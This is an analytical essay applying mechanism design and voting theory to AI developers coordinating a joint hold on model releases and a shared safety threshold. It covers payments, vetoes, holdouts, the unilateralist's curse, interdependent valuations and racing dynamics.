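max{1/2, 1 − (2/T)^(2/5)}

of the best alternative's total value, where T is that total divided by the largest value any one participant places on an alternative. The bound requires values that are not negative. With C's loss again counted as a value of 50 for the default, the hold is worth 80 and T is 80/60, or 1.33. The guaranteed share is then one half, or 40 million, which is less than the developers would have by keeping the default. The guarantee rises above one half only when T exceeds about 11. Since T cannot be larger than the number of participants, that takes at least 12 of them.

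Monroe and Waggoner also let the organisers cast votes on behalf of people outside the group. If the organisers knew the hold was worth 300 million to the public, their votes would raise its chance of passing from 56% to 83%. The public would pay nothing, and C would be more likely to bear its loss.

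## Who holds the right to release, and can threats be rewarded?

If the hold is the default, C must pay A and B to consent to a release, which it could not afford when release was worth only 50 million to it.

Suppose that release would still cost A 60 million and B 20 million, but would now earn C 100 million. Release is then worth 20 million to the three together, and C can buy the others' consent:

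| Developer | Valuation of release | Payment | Result compared with a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −60 | receives 65 | +5 |
| B | −20 | receives 25 | +5 |
| C | +100 | pays 90 | +10 |
| Sum | +20 | 0 | +20 |

If release is the default, A and B would pay at most 80 million to prevent it and C would want at least 100 million, so C releases and pays nobody. The model would also be released if holding were the default, but the payoffs would differ. Compared with a hold, C ends up 100 million ahead instead of 10 million, and A ends up 60 million behind instead of 5 million ahead. The right to release is therefore worth 90 million to C.

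### When the default changes the decision

The idea that initial rights affect only who pays comes from the economist Ronald Coase. According to Segal and Whinston's *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, the Coase theorem holds that without transaction costs, parties reach efficient agreements whoever holds the rights at the start. Medema's *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (2020) calls the theorem one of the most influential and controversial ideas in postwar economics. Private information is one of the transaction costs that the theorem assumes away.

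Suppose only A and C are involved, and A's harm from a release and C's profit from it are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best fixed payment is 0.5, whether the default is to release or to hold back. If A's harm is above 0.5 and C's profit is below 0.5, C holds back under either default. If the harm is below 0.5 and the profit is above 0.5, C releases under either default. In the remaining half of cases, one of them refuses the payment and the default stands. For example, when the harm is 0.9 and the profit is 0.6, C releases if that is the default and holds back otherwise.

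*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) explains how the default right affects what people claim. In its example, a factory pollutes a town. If the factory has the right to pollute, residents must pay it to stop, so each understates the harm. Residents overstate the harm if each has a right to clean air, because the factory must then pay them. The incentive for A and B to understate or overstate harm would likewise depend on who holds the right to release.

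Neeman proposes dividing the right, so that the firm may produce up to some fraction of full capacity and residents may insist that it go no further. Someone who might end up either paying or receiving money has less to gain from exaggerating in one direction. In a case with fifteen residents, efficient voluntary bargaining is possible if the firm is entitled to produce up to a limit set between 53.1% and 53.8% of capacity. With slightly more curvature in the residents' utilities and the firm's profit, no limit makes this possible.

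The range is much wider for A and C. Suppose C may release to half its customers by default, and harm and profit are proportional to the number of customers. A and C then bid for the full right to decide, and the higher bidder pays the lower bidder half of the average bid. Neeman attributes this kind of auction to a 1985 article by William Samuelson. In a stable pattern, each bids two-thirds of its value plus 1/6, so whoever has more at stake always wins. If the harm is 0.6 and the profit 0.4, A bids 0.567 and C bids 0.433. A pays C 0.25, and C holds back completely. A avoids harm of 0.3 and C gives up profit of 0.2, so each gains 0.05. With the same harm and profit, C did not hold back when it had the full right to release and they used the bargain that split the difference between their figures.

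A short calculation gives the range of defaults for which an efficient rule exists. Let v be a developer's value and s its initial share of the right. Since v is also its chance of having the larger value, an efficient rule gives it an average result of v²/2 + K, where K is a constant. Refusing would leave it with sv. The difference is smallest when v equals s, so K must be at least s²/2. Efficient decisions are worth 2/3 on average, and the v²/2 terms use up 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for the two constants. The condition is therefore

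s² + (1 − s)² ≤ 2/3,

which holds when C may release to between 21% and 79% of its customers. This guarantee is weaker than the one fixed payments give, because a developer can still lose slightly in a particular case. It also needs harm that can be divided. If releasing to half the customers is as dangerous as releasing to all of them, the default could instead be a coin toss between a full release and a full hold.

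Segal and Whinston also analyse *liability rules*, under which C may release without consent but must pay damages. With two parties, an outsider who wants to guarantee the efficient decision needs to contribute least when damages equal the victim's expected harm. For A and C, that means damages of 0.5 and an average contribution of 0.042, compared with 0.167 if either developer held the whole right. But A loses its veto, and receives only 0.5 even when its harm is 0.9. If the parties have to balance their own budget, damages close to 0 or 1 can also leave them worse off than a simple right would.

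### When many developers must consent

If holding is the default, each of the other developers can sell its consent to a release. Suppose that C's profit from release is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 million, and that release would harm nobody, so releasing is always efficient. Each developer with a veto names a price, and C must pay all of them or hold back. A single veto holder does best by asking for 50 million, and C releases half the time. Two veto holders ask for about 33 million each, and C releases a third of the time. Five ask for about 17 million each, and C releases a sixth of the time.

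Property developers call this the *holdout problem*. *Buying from a Group* (Haghpanah, Kuvalekar and Lipnowski, 2024) describes Indian states that until recently required every resident's consent before a builder could replace an apartment complex. It also reports Theodore Bergstrom's 1978 result that when each owner of a shared good names a price for their part, the chance of a sale approaches zero. Fixed payments prevent this haggling, but only if the group can first agree on them.

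### What developers can do before anyone sets the payments

Strategy-proofness protects the choices that developers make once the terms are in place. It doesn't cover what they do beforehand to influence the terms.

Under the fixed payments, A pays 40, B pays 15 and C receives 55 for holding its model. If a fault would have kept the model off the market anyway, C can still honestly accept the 55, because it loses nothing by holding. But A's valuation of 60 assumed that C would otherwise release. A and B have paid 40 and 15 for restraint they would have had for free. Voluntary participation protected them only from ending up worse off than if C had released, which C had led them to expect.

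C can create that impression at little expense by announcing a release date and signing up customers for a trial. It can also make the threat real by building the model. Suppose the model would cost C 30 million to build and would earn 20 million on the market. Without compensation, C would not build it. If C expects 55 million for holding it back, C builds it and gains 25 million, while A and B pay 55 million and the group has spent 30 million on a model that nobody uses. An auditor would have to conclude that C would release the model if it were not compensated, because the 30 million is already spent and release would still bring in 20 million.

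Payments can also attract new claimants. A and B can afford at most 80 million between them, and C takes 55 million, which leaves 25 million. If a fourth company builds a similar model and demands 30 million, A and B cannot pay both companies, and the hold fails. If the fourth company demands only 20 million, they can pay, but a fifth company then has a reason to build a model and demand payment too.

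Reversing the default removes this reward, because a developer that needs consent to release cannot charge for holding back. A liability rule has the same effect, since C would have to pay if it carried out its threat. But both rules tempt A and B to exaggerate the harm they would suffer, or to take on contracts that make them more vulnerable to a release by C.

### Being paid not to sell

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, work out how much a threat of this kind can earn. Their motivating case is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia did not want the missiles but feared that other countries would get them. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine 350 million dollars in economic aid and another 350 million to dismantle weapons, and observers assumed that Russia had cancelled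 debts of about 900 million.

In their model, a seller has one item, and each possible buyer suffers a loss if another buyer gets it. The size of the loss depends on which buyer that is. The seller announces in advance that if a buyer refuses to take part, the item will go to whichever rival would harm that buyer most. If everyone takes part and no buyer values the item at more than the harm its purchase would do to the others, the seller keeps the item and charges each buyer the largest loss it could have suffered.

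Suppose C could license a finished model to either A or B. Each would gain 30 million from the licence, but A would lose 60 million if B got it, and B would lose 40 million if A did. C licenses the model to neither and collects 60 million from A for keeping it from B and 40 million from B for keeping it from A, 100 million in total. If C licensed the model, it could earn at most 90 million, with A paying 30 million for the licence and 60 million to keep it from B.

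A and B would do better if both refused to take part, because C would then keep the model and collect nothing. But if either refuses, the other can take part alone and get the licence for just under 30. Each therefore does best to take part whatever the other does. Jehiel and colleagues note that their scheme resists collusion only if the buyers cannot pay one another.

Not selling is efficient here, since a sale would do more harm than good, but A and B pay 100 million to the company that created the danger. When the seller doesn't know the buyers' valuations, it can sell too often or too rarely, but it still profits from the threat. In an example with two buyers, where gains and harms are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the seller collects 1.11 on average, more than the item could be worth to either buyer.

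All this works only if the seller can commit to carrying out its threat against a buyer that refuses, and to not selling to a rival after taking the money. Ukraine could make its promise credible by destroying the weapons, but a developer that deleted a model in front of witnesses would prove little, because it could have kept another copy. A follow-up paper, *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006), finds that a seller may destroy an unsold item, or threaten to destroy it if a buyer stays away. The payments to Ukraine are consistent with the economic model but do not test it, because governments had many other reasons to help a new state disarm.

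### Staying outside the agreement

A developer that wants the hold can also profit from refusing to join. Under a veto rule, its refusal stops the hold. But suppose A and C can make a deal without B, and B has no model of its own to hold back. A can pay C the whole 55 and still gain 5. B stays out because it then gains 20, instead of the 5 it would gain by paying its share. The hold still happens, but only because A values it enough to pay for it alone.

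More is lost when everyone's restraint matters. Let three developers, D, E and F, each lose 15 million by holding back, and let each developer's restraint be worth 16 million to each of the other two:

| Who holds back | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | +17 | +17 | +17 | +51 |
| E and F | +32 | +1 | +1 | +34 |
| Only F | +16 | +16 | −15 | +17 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If D stays out, E and F still gain by holding back together, so D gets 32 instead of 17. If E then left as well, F would stop holding back and E would lose its gain of 1. In the stable outcome, two join and one stays out, and the group loses a third of the possible gain.

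Each of the three developers would prefer to stay out while the other two join. If they decide simultaneously and each joins with probability q, a developer expects 17q² + 2q(1 − q) from joining and 32q² from staying out. These are equal when q is 2/17, or about 12%. At that probability, at least two developers join less than 4% of the time.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a truly voluntary agreement must include this earlier decision about whether to join. In their model of a shared good, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs can undermine the efficient outcome. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that voluntary contracting is efficient with two participants, but that with more than two, every consistent outcome is inefficient in some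 situations.

E and F could try to bring D in later by offering it 20 million. All three would then hold back, with D gaining 37 million and E and F gaining 7 million each. The decision would be efficient, but D would have earned more than twice as much by refusing at first as by joining at once. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, attribute a similar inefficiency in clubs to people who skip the stage at which members provide the shared good and negotiate for access afterwards.

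The problem also arises when the decision is not yes-or-no. *A Voluntary Participation Game with a Non-excludable Public Good* (Saijo and Yamato, 1999) studied people with identical tastes and resources who could stay out of an efficient scheme and still enjoy what it provided, and found cases in which not everyone would join. *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (Saijo and Yamato, 2010) extended this to people who differ. In one of its examples, a person who joins pays 2 and enjoys 5 units of the shared good, while one who stays out pays nothing and still enjoys 3 units. Both participants prefer to stay out. As the group grows, the cases in which everyone wants to join become rarer and eventually disappear.

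An efficient rule can therefore do worse in practice than a cruder one that more people will join. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* shows that plain voluntary contributions can produce more of the shared good on average for this reason.

### Three possible remedies

Developers could *tie the payments to past capability*, as verified by outside testers on a date before the talks began. C would then gain nothing by announcing a release or building a model after that date, and a company would have no reason to spend 30 million on a model worth 20 million. But C would still collect 55 million for a tested model that it never meant to release, because testers can verify what a model can do but not what its owner plans to do with it. The cut-off would also exclude a developer that finished a valuable model a month later, even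 if holding it back caused a real loss.

The cut-off works only if developers believe it is final. If the company expects a later agreement to pay 55 for its model with probability p, and expects to sell the model for 20 otherwise, building is worthwhile when

55p + 20(1 − p) > 30,

which is true for any p above about 29%. A group that has paid for restraint once may find it hard to persuade others that it never will again.

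*Closed membership* would limit the payments to a list of named developers. A newcomer could not join just to collect, but it could still release a model. If that release cut the hold's value to A from 60 to 30, A would refuse to pay 40 and the hold would fail. A and B would then have good reason to reopen the list, and the newcomer would know it. A closed list is therefore credible only as long as the hold can succeed without any outsider's cooperation.

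Under the third remedy, *nothing takes effect unless everyone joins*. D would get 17 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it would no longer gain by free-riding. But if D refused, E and F would each gain 1 by going ahead without it. D does better by refusing if it thinks they are more than 17/32, or 53%, likely to go ahead. E and F would therefore have to bind themselves in advance to abandon a hold that they both still wanted.

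This rule also makes it risky to be the first to commit. If joining costs each developer 1 million in legal fees and staff time, D will join only if it thinks there is a better than 1 in 17 chance that both the others will join. If all three expect someone else to refuse, nobody joins, and their expectation proves correct. The developers could reduce this risk by signing an agreement that takes effect only once all three have signed, as long as the expensive work can wait until then.

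The remedies work better together. A named list prevents newcomers from claiming a veto, a past date prevents members from inflating their claims, and requiring every member to join prevents free-riding among them. Combining these with payments set in advance gives the veto rule with fixed payments. This rule still does not bind companies outside the list, and it still pays members that never intended to release.

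A state could deal with outsiders by imposing the same legal hold on every developer, including newcomers, none of whom could ask to be paid for obeying it. C would then need an exemption if its model were worth 100 million, and the holdout problem would return if every rival had to consent. Dixit and Olson themselves propose a form of coercion to restore efficiency. Neeman suggests compulsory arbitration, in which any party can require the others to accept an efficient decision with payments. He shows, under restrictive assumptions, that the resulting loss to unwilling parties shrinks rapidly as the number of residents grows, but this offers little reassurance when there are only three companies.

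## What if the developers disagree about a danger they share?

The earlier theorems assume that each developer's valuation of the hold is *private*, meaning that no other developer's information would change it. But A may value the hold at 60 million partly because it fears an accident, and the best evidence about that accident could be C's tests of its own model. If A learned that those tests had found nothing worrying, it might lower its valuation to 20 million. Economists call valuations *interdependent* when one participant's information would change another's valuation in this way.

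That assumption is doubtful for AI developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that even those who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. If they disagree because they have run different tests, A can honestly report its valuation and still regret the decision after seeing C's results.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) studies groups whose members all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of what that is. Any member can act alone, and does so if it estimates that the action's value is positive. The larger the group, the more likely it is that some member overestimates a harmful action's value enough to take it.

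Suppose that releasing a model is truly worth −1 to the group. Each developer's estimate is this value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer wrongly releases the model if its error exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that at least one of n developers releases is

1 − Φ(1)ⁿ,

or 40% for three developers and 58% for five. None of them is selfish, and their estimates are too low as often as too high. The harm comes from letting the highest estimate decide.

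Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic developer decides. If release is truly worth +1, a group of three developers will all approve it with probability Φ(1)³, or 60%, and a group of five with probability 42%. A veto rule for the joint hold has the same weakness. If the hold is truly worth +1 to everyone, at least one of three developers will mistakenly refuse it 40% of the time.

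The table compares these rules with two others, on the same assumptions. It gives the chance of a wrong decision:

| Rule | Three developers, release worth −1 | Three developers, release worth +1 | Five developers, release worth −1 | Five developers, release worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer may release | 40% | 0.4% | 58% | 0.01% |
| All must consent to release | 0.4% | 40% | 0.01% | 58% |
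| Majority vote | 7% | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Average of all estimates | 4% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

Majority voting does well here because independent errors tend to cancel out. If all the developers relied on the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and every rule in the table would fail 16% of the time.

### Allowing for what the others must think

A rational developer would be more cautious than its own estimate of the danger suggests. Its decision to release matters only if nobody else releases, and in that case the others have probably seen evidence of greater danger. Experienced bidders at auctions similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually the bidder with the highest estimate.

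Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious a developer should be if the true value is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single developer should release whenever its estimate is above zero. If there are two developers, each should release only when its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only when it is above 1.

To see why, suppose one of two developers has an estimate of 0.4. On average, half of any estimate is error, so the expected true value from this estimate alone is 0.2. But if the other developer follows the same rule and holds back, its estimate must be below 0.54. This lowers the expected value to about −0.06, so the first developer should hold back too.

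The calculation requires every developer to know how reliable the others' estimates are and to trust them to make the same adjustment. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this. They suggest that developers share their data where possible, and otherwise leave the decision to the group or to one developer. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest developer decide, would remove the bias, although it would ignore everyone else's evidence. Under that rule, in the example where release is worth −1, the chance of a mistake would stay at 16% however many developers there were.

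Careful reasoning does not make a vote that requires unanimity accurate, either. Suppose three developers vote on a hold that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each runs a private test that is correct two times in three, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If they pooled their results and followed the majority, they would be right 74% of the time. If each voted according to its own test and the hold required all three to vote yes, they would be right only 63% of the time.

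A developer with a reassuring test can improve on this by reasoning that its vote matters only if the other two vote yes. Two worrying tests would outweigh its own, so perhaps it should vote yes too. But if every developer with a reassuring test did so, no one could infer anything about the tests from a yes vote. In the stable outcome, a developer with a reassuring test votes yes 32% of the time, and the group is right 65% of the time.

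Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested voting under a unanimity rule in the laboratory in 2000. Individual subjects responded to the rule's strategic incentives, but the theory of strategic voting predicted the groups' decisions less well.

### A ballot with three choices

If a hold requires unanimity, a developer may vote no because it has mildly reassuring evidence about the danger or because the hold would ruin its business. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) propose separating the two. Each member can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto, and the proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it.

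In the example with three tests, a developer with a worrying result votes yes, and one with a reassuring result votes no but doesn't use its veto. The group is then right 74% of the time, as often as if it had pooled its evidence. Under unanimity, it is right about 88% as often, which matches the figure Bouton and colleagues give.

Members still have a reason to use the veto when their evidence is strong enough. In the example, a worrying test result is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If a reassuring result were at least four times as likely without the danger as with it, it would outweigh two worrying ones, and a developer with a reassuring result should veto the hold.

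The rule has a second stable outcome, in which members use only yes and veto and do no better than under unanimity, but Bouton and colleagues consider it a less credible prediction. They also prove that for members who weigh the two mistakes alike, some required number of yes votes always lets the group make full use of its evidence. Every member keeps a veto, and none expects to do worse than under unanimity.

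The veto can also make discussion before the vote more honest. In a 2014 version of the paper, Bouton and colleagues point out that a member who opposes the proposal whatever the evidence has no need to lie about its test, because it can block the proposal anyway. Under a majority vote, it would claim to have reassuring evidence to persuade the others to vote against the proposal. Other research they cite finds that vetoes hinder honest discussion when members are unsure of one another's preferences, so this advantage may not be general.

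C is such an opponent if it would lose 50 million from the hold whatever the tests find. It would then veto every time, and the better ballot would make no difference. A and B could remove its reason to veto by paying it 55 million. But C would then gain 5 million from any hold, whether or not the model was safe, and would vote yes whatever its own tests had found.

### Why payments distort the evidence

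The payment also affects what C tells the others. Under the fixed payments of 40, 15 and −55, C wants A and B to accept, so it has reason to exaggerate the danger. If the terms are still open, C may do better by playing down the danger. An accident with its model would hurt C as well, so admitting the danger would make its loss from a hold look smaller and weaken its claim to compensation. A likewise has reason to hide its own worrying results while the developers negotiate the payments, because those results would show how much A stands to gain from a hold.

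Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove that better-designed payments generally cannot solve this problem. Except in special cases, no payments can make honesty compatible with efficient decisions once each participant's information has more than one dimension, even if honesty only has to be best on average. The result holds even when the payments don't have to balance, so a funder with unlimited money would not help.

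To see why, consider two ways in which C might arrive at a valuation of −50. It might expect to lose 60 million in sales and avoid 10 million in accident costs, or to lose 90 million in sales and avoid 40 million. Suppose an accident would cost A and B as much as it costs C, and that they also have other reasons to value the hold, worth 15 to A and 10 to B:

| C's private information | A | B | C | Sum | Efficient decision |
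|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales 60, accident costs 10 | 25 | 20 | −50 | −5 | no hold |
| Lost sales 90, accident costs 40 | 55 | 50 | −50 | +55 | hold |

An efficient rule must treat the two cases differently, but C's preferences are the same in both, so the same report gives C its best combination of decision and payment. Under the fixed payments, for example, C would report the higher accident costs in both cases. If the danger were actually low, A would then pay 40 for a hold worth only 25 to A.

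The group could pay C exactly 50 for a hold, which would leave C indifferent between reporting high and low accident costs. But if C valued a hold at −49, it would always report high costs, and at −51 it would always report low ones. The group can't base the payment on C's stated loss, because C would then overstate it. The economist Sushil Bikhchandani describes the general problem, which is that others care only about a participant's estimate of the common value, so no single number captures both what the participant knows and what the others need to know.

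Payments could work if each developer's information reduced to a single number. If D has evidence d and E has evidence e, the hold is worth d + e/2 to D and e + d/2 to E, so it is efficient when d + e is positive. However, the funder's promise would pay D the whole of E's valuation, e + d/2, which depends on D's own report. D would therefore gain 50 cents for each dollar by which it exaggerated d.

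The remedy is to calculate E's valuation at the point where D's report would just change the decision, which is d = −e. The payment to D becomes e/2, which D cannot influence. Its result from a hold is

d + e/2 + e/2 = d + e,

so D wants the hold exactly when it is efficient. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that a rule of this kind exists whenever the alternatives that a participant's evidence favours most for itself are also those it favours most for the group. Evidence of a shared danger would often satisfy this condition. But an outsider must still supply a third of the surplus, and D's honesty is safe only if E is honest too, because the hold's value to D depends on E's true evidence.

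In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) studied decision rules under which honesty is each participant's best choice, whatever evidence the others have. They showed that if the rule uses no randomness and participants' information has several dimensions, then in all but exceptional cases the rule must make the same decision whatever anyone reports. Private valuations are one exception, which is why the veto rules with fixed payments in the earlier sections can respond to the developers' wishes.

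Developers could still use fixed payments when their valuations are interdependent, but honesty would no longer be guaranteed to be safe. B might accept a payment of 15, then discover that A and C had evidence that would have led it to refuse. A weaker standard requires only that each participant's choice be best given what the rule reveals about the others. Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2007), in *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation*, give an example in which a group can meet that standard, so the impossibility does not always hold under it.

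The 2001 theorem also assumes that the participants' information is independent, an assumption Jehiel and Moldovanu call seriously restrictive. Tests for the same danger should tend to agree, so the group could fine a developer whose report differed from what the others' reports predicted. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that such methods would make some efficient rules possible, but note that known versions may require unlimited payments, which no company could make.

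McLean and Postlewaite show that modest additional payments can restore honest reporting when each participant is "informationally small", meaning that its evidence adds little to what the others know together. Three developers that had all tested the same published model might meet this condition, but C would not if it alone had access to its unreleased model.

### Waiting until the outcome is known

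Another solution is to delay the payments. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) proposes a rule in which the group makes its decision, the participants see what it was worth to them, and they settle the final payments only after that.

In the table above, the group could promise to pay C whatever the hold turned out to be worth to A and B. If the accident costs were 10, A and B would gain 45 together and C would lose 5 overall after the payment, so it would not want a hold. If the costs were 40, A and B would gain 105 and C would gain 55 overall. C therefore does best by reporting its evidence truthfully. A and B have no reason to misstate their gains afterwards as long as their own payments do not depend on what they report.

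Mezzetti's rule also balances the budget, but it doesn't protect a veto. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, Kunimoto and Zhang (2020) apply it to a buyer and a seller whose valuations each depend partly on the other's information. In their main example, it never gives both a reason to take part. They design another two-stage rule that does secure participation in many cases and requires payments only if the trade happens. This rule can fail if the buyer's valuation depends much more on the seller's information than the seller's valuation depends on the buyer's. A could well be in that position, since it would be paying C to hold back a model that only C has tested.

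A rule that makes developers pay for harm after it happens breaks down in a catastrophe, because the payments come too late. Suppose a release would earn developer C 50 million but carry a 1% chance of an accident that costs others 20 billion. The expected harm is 200 million, so C should hold back. But if C has only 2 billion to pay with, its expected payment is just 20 million, so releasing is more profitable. After a bad enough accident, there might also be no court left to collect the money and nobody left to receive it.

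Developers also learn little about a rare danger from an uneventful release. If the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, a release without a catastrophe lowers the probability that it is 10% only from 50% to 48%. If the developers hold back, nobody can see whether they prevented an accident. A and B could not say afterwards what the hold had been worth to them, so the final payments would again depend on estimates. Delayed payments therefore suit frequent, limited harms, such as service failures, much better than the dangers that would justify a hold.

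### Making a warning believable

If payments cannot get developers to reveal their evidence, developers might share it voluntarily. The 2026 paper *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines this possibility. In its model, two competing laboratories each have a private warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

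In the first result, which the paper calls a *hysteresis trap*, the laboratories are so afraid of losing their place in the race that they set too high a threshold of risk for acting. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce coordinated action. The second result is that a laboratory that discloses selectively, to make a warning look more severe, can undermine its rival's confidence in the evidence they share.

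A hypothetical case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that a class of models is dangerous. C's system raises an alarm 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. If C always reports honestly, a reported alarm raises A's estimate to 69%. But if A believes that C would also claim an alarm half the time when its system had raised none, the same report raises A's estimate only to 30%. If A holds back only when it thinks danger is more likely than not, it will ignore a genuine warning in the second case.

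A visible accident would be harder to dismiss, but it might not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, a limited disaster makes the competitors more worried but leaves them under the same pressure to deploy first, and under some conditions it speeds them up. The disaster has a lasting effect only if it leads to measures that change the payoffs, such as legal liability.

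Developers may also prefer to say nothing. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that a company may face legal claims and damage to its reputation if it discloses a risk before it has a remedy. Some suggested legal protection for such disclosures, with the most sensitive details going only to trusted technical bodies. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies report AI risks, finds that most publicly acknowledge none, and that companies that disclose risks get little credit and may attract criticism. If C stayed silent, A would therefore learn almost nothing about whether C had found a danger.

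According to the early-warning model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A could perhaps verify C's warning by running C's tests on C's unreleased model. C would have good commercial reasons to refuse, since this access could also help A catch up. An independent tester could examine the model without passing its secrets to A, but A would then have to trust the tester.

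## Would developers need payments to keep to a common safety threshold?

A joint hold is all or nothing, but developers could also agree on how much caution to require. A *safety threshold* is the level of assessed risk or capability above which no developer may release a model. A lax threshold stops only the most dangerous models, and each tightening stops more. Developers that start with no threshold can choose a level through a series of yes-or-no votes, each on one further tightening.

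### Tightening the threshold step by step

Suppose there are three possible steps, with these values in millions of dollars:

| Step | A | B | C | Sum | Payments | Results for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +30 | +15 | −10 | +35 | A pays 10, B pays 5, C receives 15 | +20, +10, +5 |
| Second | +20 | +5 | −20 | +5 | A pays 17, B pays 5, C receives 22 | +3, 0, +2 |
| Third | +10 | −5 | −40 | −35 | none would work | |

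The group does best with two steps, which are worth 40 million to it. Without payments, C vetoes the first step, so there is no threshold. With the payments in the table, the first two steps pass if B votes yes when it breaks even. The third step fails whatever the payments are.

The developers must set the payments for every step before they vote on any of them. If they negotiated payments for the second step after the first had passed, readily accepting the first step would show that a developer could afford to pay more. Anticipating this, a developer might refuse a good first step to protect its bargaining position.

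Fixing the payments does not quite make honest voting safe, because the voting ends as soon as a step fails. Suppose that C has to build a testing team before it can comply, so it loses 20 on the first step and only 10 on the second. With payments of 15 and 22, it has a net loss of 5 on the first step and a net gain of 12 on the second. C should accept the first step if it expects the second to pass and refuse it otherwise, so it again has to guess how A and B will vote.

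Honest voting is each developer's best choice, whatever the others do, if every developer's gains after payments come before its losses. No developer then has to accept a step at a loss to reach a later gain. A developer also has no reason to refuse a good step for fear of a bad one later, because it can veto the bad step when it comes.

The group can often fix this by paying for set-up costs early. If C received 22 for the first step and 15 for the second, it would gain on both. The developers could also vote on both steps together, with C receiving 37, but that risks losing both. If C's losses turned out to be 10 and 30, the developers would still adopt the first step and its gain of 35 if they voted separately, but C would refuse the package. The theorem on fixed payments covers one yes-or-no decision, so it does not prove that a series of these votes is the best way to choose among several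 thresholds.

In 1980, Hervé Moulin published a rule for choosing a level without payments. Each participant names its favourite level, and the group adopts the median. No participant can gain by misreporting its favourite if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each participant has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they lie from it in either direction. In the example, A wants three steps, B wants two and C wants none, so the median is two. C cannot lower the median by exaggerating because C's choice is already below it, and A cannot raise it because A's choice is already above it.

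Here the median happens to be the efficient threshold, but C loses 30 million and has no veto. Like a majority vote, the rule also doesn't account for how much anyone loses.

Moulin showed that adding fixed ballots, which no participant casts, produces a family of voting rules under which no one gains by misreporting their preference. If the group adds two ballots for "no threshold" to the three real ones, the median of the five is always the lowest real ballot, so every developer has a veto. Voting step by step amounts to using this version of Moulin's rule with the developers' preferences after the payments. The payments raise C's favourite level from zero steps to two.

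### Two companies and a moving limit

In the example, C's loss of 10 million on the first step is an assumption. A real developer would have to work out its valuation by comparing the threshold with what its rivals would do without one. If they would slow down anyway, it may need no payment to join them.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without an agreement. Each company can advance its capability at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Either company can exceed that level, but once the more capable one does, a disaster can strike that permanently ends both companies' profits. The *hazard*, the rate at which the disaster tends to arrive, does not fall as the leader gets further above the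 safe level.

If the companies' capabilities are k₁ and k₂, the first earns profit at the rate

e^(αk₁ − βk₂), with α larger than β.

Its own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both leaves both better off. Starting level with each other at the safe level, the companies can race at full speed forever or *pace*, which means advancing together at speed g and never taking a risk. With a discount rate of r and a constant hazard of λ above the safe level, each unit of current profit is worth

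1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace, and 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the constant hazard rate λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth each company gives up when both slow down. A company that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps pulling away. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

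These two amounts separate three cases. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their illustrations, the cases are:

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour | What slowing down would take |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | racing | a reason beyond the companies' own profits |
| From 0.5 to 1 | racing or pacing | confidence that the rival will slow down too |
| Above 1 | pacing, but not permanent racing | nothing more, if the two start level at the safe level |

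Payments between the companies would not help two equal rivals in any of these cases. Below 0.5, slowing down makes the pair worse off, so there is no gain to fund a payment. In the middle range, both companies prefer pacing, but each may race because it expects the other to. With r = 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit and racing is worth 0.345, but a company with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340. Like A and B in the joint hold, both companies need assurance more than compensation.

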